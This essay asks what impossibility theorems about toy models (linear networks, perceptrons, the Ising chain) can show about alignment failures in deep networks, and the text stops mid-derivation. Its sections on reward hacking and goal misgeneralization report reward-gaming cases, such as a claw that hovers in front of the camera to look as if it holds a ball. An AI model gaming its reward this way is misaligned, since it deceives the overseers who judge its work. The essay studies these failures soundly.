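# What impossibility results in toy models show about alignment failures in deep networks

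## Solvable models and the phenomena they are used to study

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. If every operation in the autoencoder is linear, storing more features of the input than the list has entries never improves the reconstruction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) added a single nonlinear function, the ReLU, to the output of this linear model. When they trained it on data whose features are mostly zero, it stored more features than the list had entries.

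The linear autoencoder is a toy model, a small, deliberately simplified learning system that researchers build to study one phenomenon. It is also a solvable model, meaning that researchers can derive its optimum, or the course of its training, mathematically. Solvable models sometimes yield a negative result, which is a proof that a stated phenomenon cannot occur in the model under stated assumptions. Deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, sometimes show the phenomenon anyway. How to interpret such a mismatch matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because theorists have proved negative results about several of the ways alignment can fail.

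### Networks and training

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies an activation function σ to every entry, giving σ(Wh + b). The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is one of the simplest activation functions in use. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of a layer's output is a neuron, and the number of entries is the layer's width or dimension. Without activation functions, two layers in a row could represent only functions that one layer could, since multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product.

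In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) break a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the arrangement of layers, which defines a function f(x; θ) of the input x and the network's weights and biases θ. The data are examples, often inputs paired with correct answers. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from what they should be, such as the average squared error. The learning rule is usually some version of gradient descent, which starts from random weights. At each step, it computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the learning rate. Many developers add weight decay, which also shrinks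 each weight slightly at every step, so weights stay large only where that lowers the loss enough.

Training error is the network's error on the examples that gradient descent used, and test error is its error on examples that the developers held back. A large enough network can reach zero training error by memorizing, so test error is the better measure of whether it has found a pattern. Because the held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, a low test error gives no assurance about other kinds of input.

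Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient of a network during training. But the components interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of weights, and nobody can solve the resulting equations for a realistic network. Theorists therefore simplify, most often by making some aspect of the model linear.

### Linear in the inputs, linear in the weights

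"Linear" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A network with one input x, one hidden neuron, two weights a and b, and output a·ReLU(bx) is enough to show the difference.

Without the ReLU, the output is abx. This is the smallest deep linear network, which is a network with several layers and no activation functions. A larger one with three layers computes W₃W₂W₁x. The output is linear in the input but not in the weights, since doubling both a and b quadruples abx. This complicates training. The gradient is zero at a = b = 0 however bad the fit is, so if a network starts near that point, its loss can stay nearly flat for a long time before falling. Simon and colleagues recount a well-known 2014 result by Saxe and coauthors, who solved the training of such networks for suitably chosen initial weights and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. In their solution, the network learns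 the components of the task one after another, strongest first.

The other simplification keeps the ReLU and straightens out the dependence on the weights. Near the initial weights θ₀, calculus gives the approximation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly the output on x responds to a small change in each weight. The right-hand side is the linearized network. If the one-neuron network starts at a = b = 1, its linearized version is (a + b − 1)·ReLU(x). A sum has replaced the product of the weights, and the kink at x = 0 is still there. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, stress the general point: the linearized version of a neural network is usually not a linear neural network, since its gradient terms depend on the input in a nonlinear way.

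| Model | Output | Linear in x | Linear in a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | a·ReLU(bx) | no | no |
| Deep linear network | abx | yes | no |
| Linearized network | (a + b − 1)·ReLU(x) | no | yes, up to a constant |

In a linearized network, a gradient step on an example x′ changes the output on x by an amount given roughly by the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). In the one-neuron case, the kernel equals 2·ReLU(x)·ReLU(x′), which is zero whenever x is negative, so training on positive inputs never changes the network's output on negative ones.

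Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, under their chosen scaling of the weights, the kernel settles on a fixed form that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the initial weights, and that it stays constant throughout training. With squared error, the network's output then follows a linear differential equation, so a nonlinear network becomes a solvable model in this limit.

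Proofs about deep linear networks and proofs about linearized networks rest on quite different assumptions. A deep linear network can represent only linear functions of its input but can have complex training dynamics, whereas a linearized network can represent very complicated functions but has simple training dynamics.

### The kernel regime and feature learning

In the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, a real network stays close to its linearization. Its internal features barely change during training, and it behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, its internal features change substantially and it moves away from its linearization.

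Scale largely determines which of the two regimes a network is in. If the network's output is multiplied by a large number α, a tiny change in the weights is enough to produce the change in output needed for the task. The gradients hardly vary over so short a distance, so the linear approximation stays good throughout training. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for essentially any differentiable model whose initial output is zero, the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α over a fixed stretch of training, and the gap between the network and its linearization shrinks at the same rate. Larger initial weights have a similar effect, provided the initial output stays bounded. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, for example, multiplying all the initial weights by 10 multiplies the output by 100.

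Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment from that work, training a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly changed, although the loss still fell.

Very wide networks can learn features, so the lazy behavior in the theorem of Jacot and colleagues does not follow from width alone. Simon and colleagues explain that it depends on how the final layer is scaled down as the width grows. Scaling it by one over the square root of the width gives the kernel regime, while scaling it by one over the width gives a limit in which features change. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise attributes the difference to the relationship between initialization scale, learning rate and width.

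Deep linear networks can also be lazy or rich, which is a further reason to distinguish the two kinds of linearity. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) studies the transition between these regimes, which can be illustrated by the two-weight network abx with target ab = 1. If training starts from a = 100 and b = 0, gradient descent with small steps raises b to about 0.01 and barely changes a, so training is lazy. If it starts from a = b = 0.01, both weights must grow a hundredfold, so training is rich. *Get rich quick* (2024) describes the same pattern for two-layer linear networks, where balanced layers tend to give rich training and unbalanced ones lazy training, and confirms that a small overall scale favours the rich regime.

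Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with linearized versions, whose features stay fixed during training. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A wide ResNet, a common architecture for images, classified 91.0% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 56.7% when linearized. The lack of feature learning does lower accuracy, but probably by a good deal less than this 34-point gap. The linearized ResNet reached only 55.0% on its own training data, which the researchers attributed to a badly conditioned optimization problem, and other methods with fixed features reached 84.2% on the same test.

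### What solvable settings are good for

Simon and colleagues compare solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems whose exact solutions give physicists intuition about messier ones. In their view, these settings are useful because they point to "phenomena and mechanisms to look for" in realistic networks. Results so far support this view. Deep linear networks show plateaus, abrupt transitions and a strong dependence on the initial weights, all of which also occur in nonlinear networks. Theorists have used linearized networks to learn how an architecture favours some functions over others, and they can predict the test error of linearized networks accurately. Linearization also has some direct application, since there is evidence that fine-tuning language models is a nearly linear process.

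Linearized networks do not capture feature learning, so they often lead to large overestimates of how much data a network needs. They also bypass the difficult optimization problem that real training has to solve. Some solvable models are nonlinear in both the inputs and the weights, including models of modular arithmetic and simplified forms of attention, but each covers only a small part of what deep networks do, and no general framework connects them.

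These gaps matter less when a researcher uses a solvable model to suggest what to look for than when they use it to rule a phenomenon out. For example, a phenomenon that requires features that change during training will not appear in a linearized network, however common it is in other networks.

### Five phenomena

A layer uses **superposition** when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature disturbs the readout of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that a single decoder can recover each feature to a given accuracy, and shows that recovery depends heavily on the decoder. When two rarely active features are stored in a single number, as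 their difference, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained.

Superposition matters for alignment because it makes networks hard to inspect, though it is not itself an alignment failure. If every neuron represented one feature, an auditor could inspect a network neuron by neuron, but under superposition a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The auditor must first find the directions that carry the features. Elhage and colleagues note that this is a precondition for breaking the network into parts that people can understand.

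**Grokking** is good performance on new data that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it, in a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. That run used no weight decay. On another task in the paper, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other interventions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, so it is not limited to arithmetic, though they had to set up the training to produce it.

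The network's late improvement is not a failure, but it raises a worry about testing for alignment. Anyone who had evaluated that transformer at step 10,000, long after its training accuracy had levelled off, would have concluded that it had memorized its examples and would never do anything else. If a capability can appear so late and with so little warning, an unwanted behaviour might too.

**Shortcut learning** occurs when a network relies on a feature that is easy to use and predicts the label in training but is not the one its developers intended. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass can score well by detecting grass, even on held-out photographs from the same collection. The error appears only when the classifier is tested on a cow somewhere else, such as a beach. A network may rely on the more available feature, meaning the one that is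 easier to use, even when another feature predicts the label more reliably. Like grokking, shortcut learning matters to alignment because good test results before deployment do not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

**Goal misgeneralization** occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. It arises in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts an agent to collect more reward as it acts in an environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward came from a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication. Langosco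 and colleagues liken this failure to supervised models' reliance on unreliable features, but in their setting they can distinguish an agent that has lost its skills from one that uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They argue that the skilled agent may be more dangerous because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

That makes goal misgeneralization an alignment failure in the full sense. **Reward hacking** is one too. It means raising the proxy reward, the measurable quantity that training optimizes, in a way that lowers the true reward. Here the fault lies in the proxy reward itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball and was rewarded based on human judgments of what the camera showed. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball so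 that it seemed to be holding the ball. Language models trained with reward functions learned from human ratings have similarly produced text that scored very highly but that human raters thought was bad.

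## What follows when a theorem forbids what deep networks do

Suppose that a theorist proves reward hacking impossible in a solvable model, and an engineer then watches a deep network do it. Neither of them need have made a mistake. The theorem has the form

if A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then P does not occur,

where P is the phenomenon and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions of the proof. P occurred in the network, so at least one of the assumptions is false of that network. The theorem leaves open which one. Physicists reason in the same way about what they call no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines these as formal arguments that certain assumptions jointly contradict the predictions of a theory, so that physicists must give up at least one of them.

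When a deep network does something that a theorem about a toy model forbids, the network must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Often this was already known, since a proof may assume infinite width or infinitely small gradient steps, and no real network has either. The observation is still informative because it shows that the network departs from the assumptions by enough to change the outcome. Researchers still have to find which departure is responsible.

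### Blaming one assumption

A linear model wx + c cannot fit three data points with targets of 1 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The middle point forces c = 0, and the outer points then require w to be both −1 and 1. A deep ReLU network fits all three easily, but it differs from the linear model in depth, width and activation function, and its success does not show which difference was responsible.

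To attribute a failure to one assumption, a researcher needs to compare two models that differ only in that assumption. A network with two hidden neurons and no activation function is still linear in x, so it fails as before. If the only change is to add a ReLU to each hidden neuron, the network can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and fits all three points, so the two-neuron network failed because it lacked an activation function.

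Adding the ReLU is not enough when the network has only one hidden neuron. The output a·ReLU(bx + d) + c never changes direction as x increases, so it cannot fall from 1 to 0 and climb back to 1. The ReLU is also not necessary in general, since a linear model that receives x² as a second input fits the three points without an activation function. A controlled comparison shows that a change matters in one setting, but the same change may be useless or unnecessary in another.

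In practice, it is hard to change only one factor in such comparisons. For example, when Chizat and colleagues linearized their image classifiers, they prevented feature learning but also made the optimization problem harder.

An assumption is decisive if the proof of a negative result fails without it. But the result may still be true without the assumption, because another proof may not need it. To show that dropping the assumption makes the ruled-out behavior possible, one needs an example of that behavior.

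### Whether P is the same thing in both places

The inference rests on the unstated premise that P is defined and measured the same way in the theorem and in the experiment. This premise can easily be false for superposition, since whether a layer counts as representing a feature can depend on the decoder, as Shi and colleagues showed. A theorem about linear recovery would therefore not conflict with an experiment that used a ReLU decoder, even if researchers used the word "superposition" for both.

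A theorem and an experiment can also seem to conflict because the theorem is about one quantity and the experiment reports another. A classifier's accuracy depends only on whether the right class gets the highest score, whereas its loss also depends on the margin. The loss can therefore fall smoothly while accuracy stays flat and then jumps, so a proof that the loss never drops suddenly is compatible with a sudden rise in accuracy.

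The P in the theorem may also differ from the problem people are worried about. A linear autoencoder gains nothing from superposition, but an auditor can't conclude from this that its neurons are easy to read. The reconstruction depends only on the product of the encoder and decoder matrices, so multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves every output unchanged. After that change, each neuron may respond to several features, which was the reason for worrying about superposition.

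### Five kinds of impossibility

"Cannot occur" covers several different claims about a model, and different changes can overturn them.

| What the theorem establishes | Example | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot represent P | No linear network computes the absolute value of x | Another architecture, or other inputs |
| P is never optimal | With weight decay, a = 100 and b = 0.01 is never the best way for abx to fit the target ab = 1, since a = b = 1 gives the same output at a smaller penalty | Another loss, or training that stops before the optimum |
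| Training never reaches P | Gradient descent on abx from a = b = 0 never moves, so it never fits ab = 1 | Another starting point or learning rule |
| P needs more data than is available | Fifty examples cannot determine a linear rule with 100 unconstrained weights | More data, or prior knowledge about the rule |
| The training signal lacks the information | If the coin is always at the end of the level, the reward cannot distinguish seeking the coin from running to the end | Other levels, or another reward |

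Of these, a representational impossibility holds up best when training changes. If no setting of the weights produces P, no loss, dataset or learning rule will produce it either, as long as the architecture and inputs stay the same.

It is much easier to read too much into results about optima. The unequal weights in the second row are never optimal under weight decay, yet gradient descent from a = 100 and b = 0 quickly gets close to them and, if the weight decay is weak, stays there for a long time. An engineer who stops training at a typical point will therefore see weights close to those the theorem rules out as optimal.

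The result in the third row has the opposite weakness. It holds only when the network starts at exactly zero, which practically never happens because developers start from random weights. But the same network shows a long plateau when it starts near zero, so a negative result can explain a delay observed in real training even when it doesn't strictly apply there.

A lack of data also differs from a lack of information. In the fourth row, more examples of the same kind will determine the linear rule, and knowing that most of its weights are zero may do so too. In the fifth row, more levels with the coin at the end will never help. That limitation comes from the reward and the levels, so replacing the toy agent with a deep network does not remove it. An agent might still seek the coin because its architecture or earlier training inclined it to, but the reward could not have taught it to prefer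 the coin to the alternative.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) classifies such results along two other axes, mechanism and domain. The domain is either formal mathematical models or systems that learn from data. A theorem about a toy network seems to belong to both domains, because it is a proof about a formal model but people read it as a statement about systems that learn.

### No-go theorems in physics

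Physicists have often proved things impossible that later turned out to be possible. In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) uses some of these cases to work out what impossibility theorems can and cannot justify.

The main case is from the 1960s, when particle physicists were trying to combine two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries concern space and time. For example, an experiment gives the same result if you move the apparatus a mile away. Internal symmetries change the properties of particles, for example by turning protons into neutrons, which the strong force treats alike. If the two kinds of symmetry are independent, protons and neutrons should have exactly the same mass. Their masses differ, and physicists hoped a deeper combination would explain why.

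In 1964 McGlinn proved that, under two assumptions, the symmetries could be combined only if neither affected the other. A year later O'Raifeartaigh relaxed one of the assumptions and found that other combinations were mathematically possible, but argued that they were physically unreasonable. Coleman and Mandula proved a more general result in 1967, within a physical theory of how particles scatter. After that, attempts to combine the symmetries largely stopped.

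In the early 1970s three groups with other aims combined them anyway, and none of their original papers referred to the Coleman–Mandula theorem. They represented symmetries with graded Lie algebras, which are more general than the ordinary Lie algebras that Coleman and Mandula had used, and the result became known as supersymmetry. The groups had dropped an assumption that was implicit in the theorem's mathematics but was not among its five stated conditions.

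Dardashti therefore treats a no-go theorem as a contradiction among several ingredients. These are the goal (here, combining the symmetries), the physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, the framework, which can be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a model, and sometimes background assumptions, such as well-confirmed predictions. Giving up any of these removes the contradiction. Physicists have usually considered giving up only the goal or a physical assumption, but Dardashti argues that the mathematical structures deserve more attention, because there is seldom much evidence for a particular structure over a more general one.

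On this account, a no-go theorem is at first a list of things to try. It can later become stronger evidence of impossibility if people explore the alternatives and each leads to a new contradiction or unacceptable consequences. Until then, Dardashti considers such theorems "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes".

Dardashti also warns against being vague about the goal, using an example from the philosopher Michael Cuffaro. Bell's theorem, a no-go theorem in quantum physics, counts against replacing quantum mechanics with a theory in which all causes act locally. It does not rule out the similar-sounding goal of simulating the same quantum correlations on an ordinary computer.

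Much of this applies to neural networks. The counterpart of the Lie algebras is whatever a theorist assumed to make the equations solvable, perhaps squared error or inputs with equal variance. Theorists don't present these assumptions as claims about real networks, so readers can easily overlook them when asking why a real network behaves differently.

Deep learning differs from this case in physics in two important ways. First, physicists could reasonably give up the goal of combining the symmetries because nobody had done it before supersymmetry, but once a deep network has shown P, researchers can't deny that P is possible. Second, a researcher can replace one loss with another and retrain, whereas physicists can't change the symmetries of spacetime. Simon and colleagues list "excellent experimental control" among the advantages of studying deep learning. If the network is small enough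 to retrain many times, an experiment may settle disputes over which assumption to blame, which can last for decades in physics.

*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch 2023) takes a similar view and compares a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. A no-go theorem shows that one combination does not open the lock. Their example is Arrow's theorem, which states that with three or more options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions for every possible set of rankings. In the 1990s the US Forest Service had to involve groups with conflicting preferences in land-use planning for a proposed oil and gas lease. Freeborn and colleagues argue that the alternative plans had a natural order, so the procedure did not have to handle every conceivable set of rankings, and a majority winner existed.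 The impossibility depended on which inputs the procedure had to handle. A negative result about a network can likewise depend on the data, and can fail to hold for the same architecture on other data.

Freeborn and colleagues have in mind people trying to achieve what a theorem forbids, for whom each untried combination on the lock is an opportunity. In AI safety, the forbidden outcome P is often a failure, so each untried combination is a way it might still happen.

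### Three situations

The simplest case is when a theorem rules out a behavior in a toy model, but researchers have already seen that behavior in deep networks. Nobody will be misled about whether it can happen. The theorem still helps explain the behavior, because it narrows the search for a cause to the ways the network departs from the theorem's assumptions.

It is more dangerous when a theorem forbids P in the toy model and nobody has looked for P in deep networks. The theorem shows that deep networks are safe from P only if they meet its assumptions, or come close enough for the conclusion to still hold, and it provides no evidence that they do. People may infer that deep networks are safe anyway, since they have no contrary observation to make them suspicious. Researchers have extended negative results too far in this way before, as with perceptrons, an early kind of neural network,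 and the Ising chain, a one-dimensional model of a magnet. *Impossibility Results in AI* recommends looking for impossibility theorems partly because they can improve risk management. They can, but applying a theorem outside its assumptions makes risk management worse, because it discourages people from looking for P.

An absence of reports is little evidence that P doesn't occur unless someone has searched in a way that would have found it. For instance, a thousand experiments would have shown no sign of grokking if they had all stopped soon after the network fitted its training data.

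Sometimes the toy model never excluded P, and people believed it did until someone analysed it better. In physics, for example, John von Neumann claimed in 1932 to have proved that hidden variables, meaning unobserved properties that would complete the quantum description, were impossible. Dardashti recounts what followed. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that the proof assumed what it was supposed to establish. In 1963 two physicists who did not know of her objection still called the proof "rather decisive". In 1966 John Bell argued that the formal proof did not support von Neumann's informal conclusion, and in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misread von Neumann's claim.

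Before looking for what makes deep networks different, researchers can easily run the toy network under conditions the proof did not cover, with other data or other initial weights. If the toy network then shows the behavior the theorem seemed to forbid, there is no mismatch to explain, and the search would be a waste of time.

### Can a toy model justify a safety claim?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a model can teach us anything about the world when nobody has shown that it resembles the world. This disagreement applies directly to the forward argument from a toy model to the safety of deep networks.

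Till Grüne-Yanoff has argued since 2009 that we can learn about the world from a model that doesn't represent any real system. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, he writes that we learn from a model when it justifies a change in our confidence in a hypothesis about the world, including hypotheses about what is possible or impossible. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which two types of token move whenever more than half of their neighbours are of the other type. The tokens soon separate into clusters. The board doesn't represent any real city, but the result gives anyone who was sure that segregation requires racist preferences a reason to be less sure.

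Another of Grüne-Yanoff's examples is closer to a negative result. Researchers used soil and weather data to simulate the population of a Native American settlement in the US Southwest. They tried many possible rules for when households would split or leave, all based on harvests, but no simulation reproduced the complete exodus that occurred. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that this failure should raise confidence that such rules cannot produce the exodus, and that a model needs another factor, such as social or cultural attractions elsewhere.

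This argument has the same form, and the same gap, as one based on a theorem that forbids what deep networks do. The simulations are evidence that something was missing, but concluding that it was cultural requires trusting the harvest data and the rest of the model. A theorem is stronger than the simulations in that it covers every model that meets its assumptions, not only those someone tried, but it is no more help in identifying what was missing.

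In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), Roberto Fumagalli argues that minimal models can teach us about real systems only if someone adds information or presuppositions about those systems. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), also by Fumagalli, examines what "minimal" means. If a minimal model is one with no similarity to anything real, there may be hardly any such models, and the claim that we learn from them is nearly empty. If it is a model whose similarity to a particular system nobody has yet determined, Fumagalli thinks the claim is trivial.

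The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that people learn from a model only by combining it with what they already know. The settlement model used real soil and weather data, so it had some link to its target from the start. Casini takes a middle position in *Not-so-minimal Models*, arguing that a model with few links to the world can still explain real events if it is externally valid, meaning its results hold outside the model.

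Those who defend learning from toy models often appeal to a model's credibility, meaning that its parts fit together as they would in a realistic novel. Sjölin Wirling replies in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* that coherent fiction can describe impossible things. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, for example, police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen, yet the story is perfectly coherent. Telling which credible models describe real possibilities requires the right kind of background knowledge, and Sjölin Wirling finds that nobody has specified what that is. For the same reason, the elegance of a solvable model is a poor guide to whether it describes a real possibility.

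A later round of the debate concerned two senses of "possible". Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out, and objectively possible if it really could happen. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli denies that this distinction settles the matter and argues that minimal models cannot by themselves justify claims of objective possibility about real systems. Safety claims are about objective possibility. "We know of no way for this network to hack its reward" describes only what people know, and it would be a mistake to deploy the network as though it meant "this network cannot hack its reward".

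For neural networks, I would side with Grüne-Yanoff about positive results and with Fumagalli about negative ones.

If a toy network shows a behavior, then neural networks can show it, because a toy network is a neural network. This holds whether or not the toy network resembles a large one. A proof that a toy network cannot show the behavior establishes only that not all neural networks show it. Applying that result to a large network requires an argument connecting the two.

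Toy networks share gradient descent and often much else with large ones, but for a result to carry over, the similarities have to include the assumptions on which the proof depends. Simon and colleagues expect problems in the other direction too, with a theory suited to realistic networks breaking down in many small or handcrafted cases.

Without evidence for such a link, a theorem may lower the chance of P only slightly. As a rough calculation, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network will show P and a 20% chance that it meets the theorem's assumptions, and treats the two questions as independent. The theorem rules out P in that 20% of cases and changes nothing in the rest, so the chance of P falls from 50% to 40%. If they know that the network violates an assumption, but not whether the violation matters, the theorem gives them no reason to lower their estimate. A larger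 reduction would require evidence about the network itself, or experiments in which P stays absent as researchers make the toy model more like the network, one assumption at a time.

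## Two negative results that were extended too far: perceptrons and the Ising chain

Researchers proved a negative result about each of two simple models, the perceptron and the Ising chain. People then believed that these results also held for richer systems, where they are false. The proofs are short enough that a reader can see where the extension goes wrong.

The smallest perceptron is a single threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt, who pioneered these machines, proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, a simple training rule finds one in a finite number of steps. For some tasks, however, no such setting exists.

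### Why one threshold unit cannot compute XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ computes it. Each possible input then imposes a condition:

| Inputs | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No training method can find suitable weights, because none exist.

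The contradiction arises because each input adds the same amount to the sum whatever the other input is. An extra unit can make one input's effect depend on the other. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a network with a hidden unit, meaning a unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, which it can do with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2, and its threshold is 0.5. For the four inputs in the table, its sums are 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it computes XOR.

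All of this was already known when *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. In a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that several layers can realize any logical function. But Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

### Parity and the order of a perceptron

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert analysed a larger machine. Its input is a "retina" of points, each on or off. Fixed tests, which they call partial predicates, each return 0 or 1 depending on some of the points, and a threshold unit then takes a weighted vote of the results. Training adjusts only the weights of the vote, which is why people call the machine a single-layer perceptron although it works in two stages.

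The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its partial predicates examines. Minsky and Papert write in their introduction, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory". Without some limit of this kind, one partial predicate could compute the whole answer and the vote could pass it on.

Minsky and Papert's result on parity shows how much the restriction matters. Parity extends XOR to n points and is true when an odd number of them are on. They proved that a perceptron computing parity must have order n, so at least one partial predicate has to depend on every point in the retina.

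One way to prove this is to suppose that a perceptron of order k computes parity, and to average its weighted sum over every way of shuffling the points. Shuffling does not change parity, so the averaged sum must still exceed the threshold exactly when m, the number of points that are on, is odd. But the averaged sum depends only on m, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k, because each partial predicate combines at most k points. As m runs from 0 to n, the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

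They also showed that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each partial predicate covers only a small region. The proof works the same way as the one for XOR. Suppose a figure has three long parallel bars, with a link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if the two links go to different bars, and in two if they go to the same bar. No partial predicate covers both ends, so each end adds its own fixed amount to the vote, as each input did in the table. Limiting only the number of points each partial predicate depends on, and not the distance between them, helps little. On a retina of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, some partial predicates would have to depend on many hundreds of points each.

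### The "sterile" extension

Minsky and Papert wrote very little about multilayer networks. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, they said they saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, such as its linearity and its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks. But they wanted researchers to test "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

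Minsky and Papert labelled this a guess. Their theorems could not support it, because the proofs depend on restricting what each partial predicate can see or compute. They also pointed out that one could build a universal computer entirely from threshold units, so they cannot have thought the limits they had proved applied to every network of such units.

The guess was about training and theory, and there was some evidence for it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and another at the Stanford Research Institute had both tried to train more than one layer in the early 1960s. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". But a few years of failed attempts did not prove that it was impossible. By 1986 researchers could train hidden units with backpropagation, which computes the gradients for every layer. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) describes a network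 from that period that learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle.

Many readers concluded something much stronger than either the theorems or the guess. Papert writes that people thought the book had proved that the neural-network approach to modelling the mind was dead, when it had shown "something much less". He accepts some of the blame, saying the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer perceptrons were the heart of the field.

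David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied at the time that people cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not either. Widrow thought the book had defined perceptrons so narrowly that it could prove they could do nothing, and that its results were irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied. But his group and the Stanford Research Institute group had largely moved to other work by about 1966, and Rosenblatt was struggling to get funding. Olazaran concludes that the book gave a final push to a decline already under way.

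O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The remark was certainly wrong, but this verdict is harsh because the remark came with an invitation to refute it. In 1988 Papert still warned that the new multilayer networks had succeeded only on toy problems and would scale badly. Deep networks have since scaled very well on many tasks, although gradient descent still has trouble learning parity on many inputs at any depth.

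### A chain of magnets

A ferromagnet such as iron can stay magnetized without an external magnetic field below a critical temperature. In 1920 the physicist Wilhelm Lenz suggested explaining this with elementary magnets that can point in only two opposite directions, and his student Ernst Ising took up the problem for a doctoral thesis.

de Oliveira (2025), in *Origins of the Ising model*, sets out the model in modern notation. Each magnet is a spin with the value +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins contribute an energy of −J if they agree and +J if they disagree, where J is positive. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant.

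Agreement lowers the energy, but there are many more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. The free energy combines these two effects. For a given kind of arrangement, it is E − kT ln W, where W is the number of arrangements of that kind. The kind with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

Start with a row of N spins that all agree, and flip every spin to the right of some point. Only one pair of neighbours now disagrees. This boundary, a domain wall, costs energy 2J, and it can sit in about N places. It therefore changes the free energy by

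2J − kT ln N.

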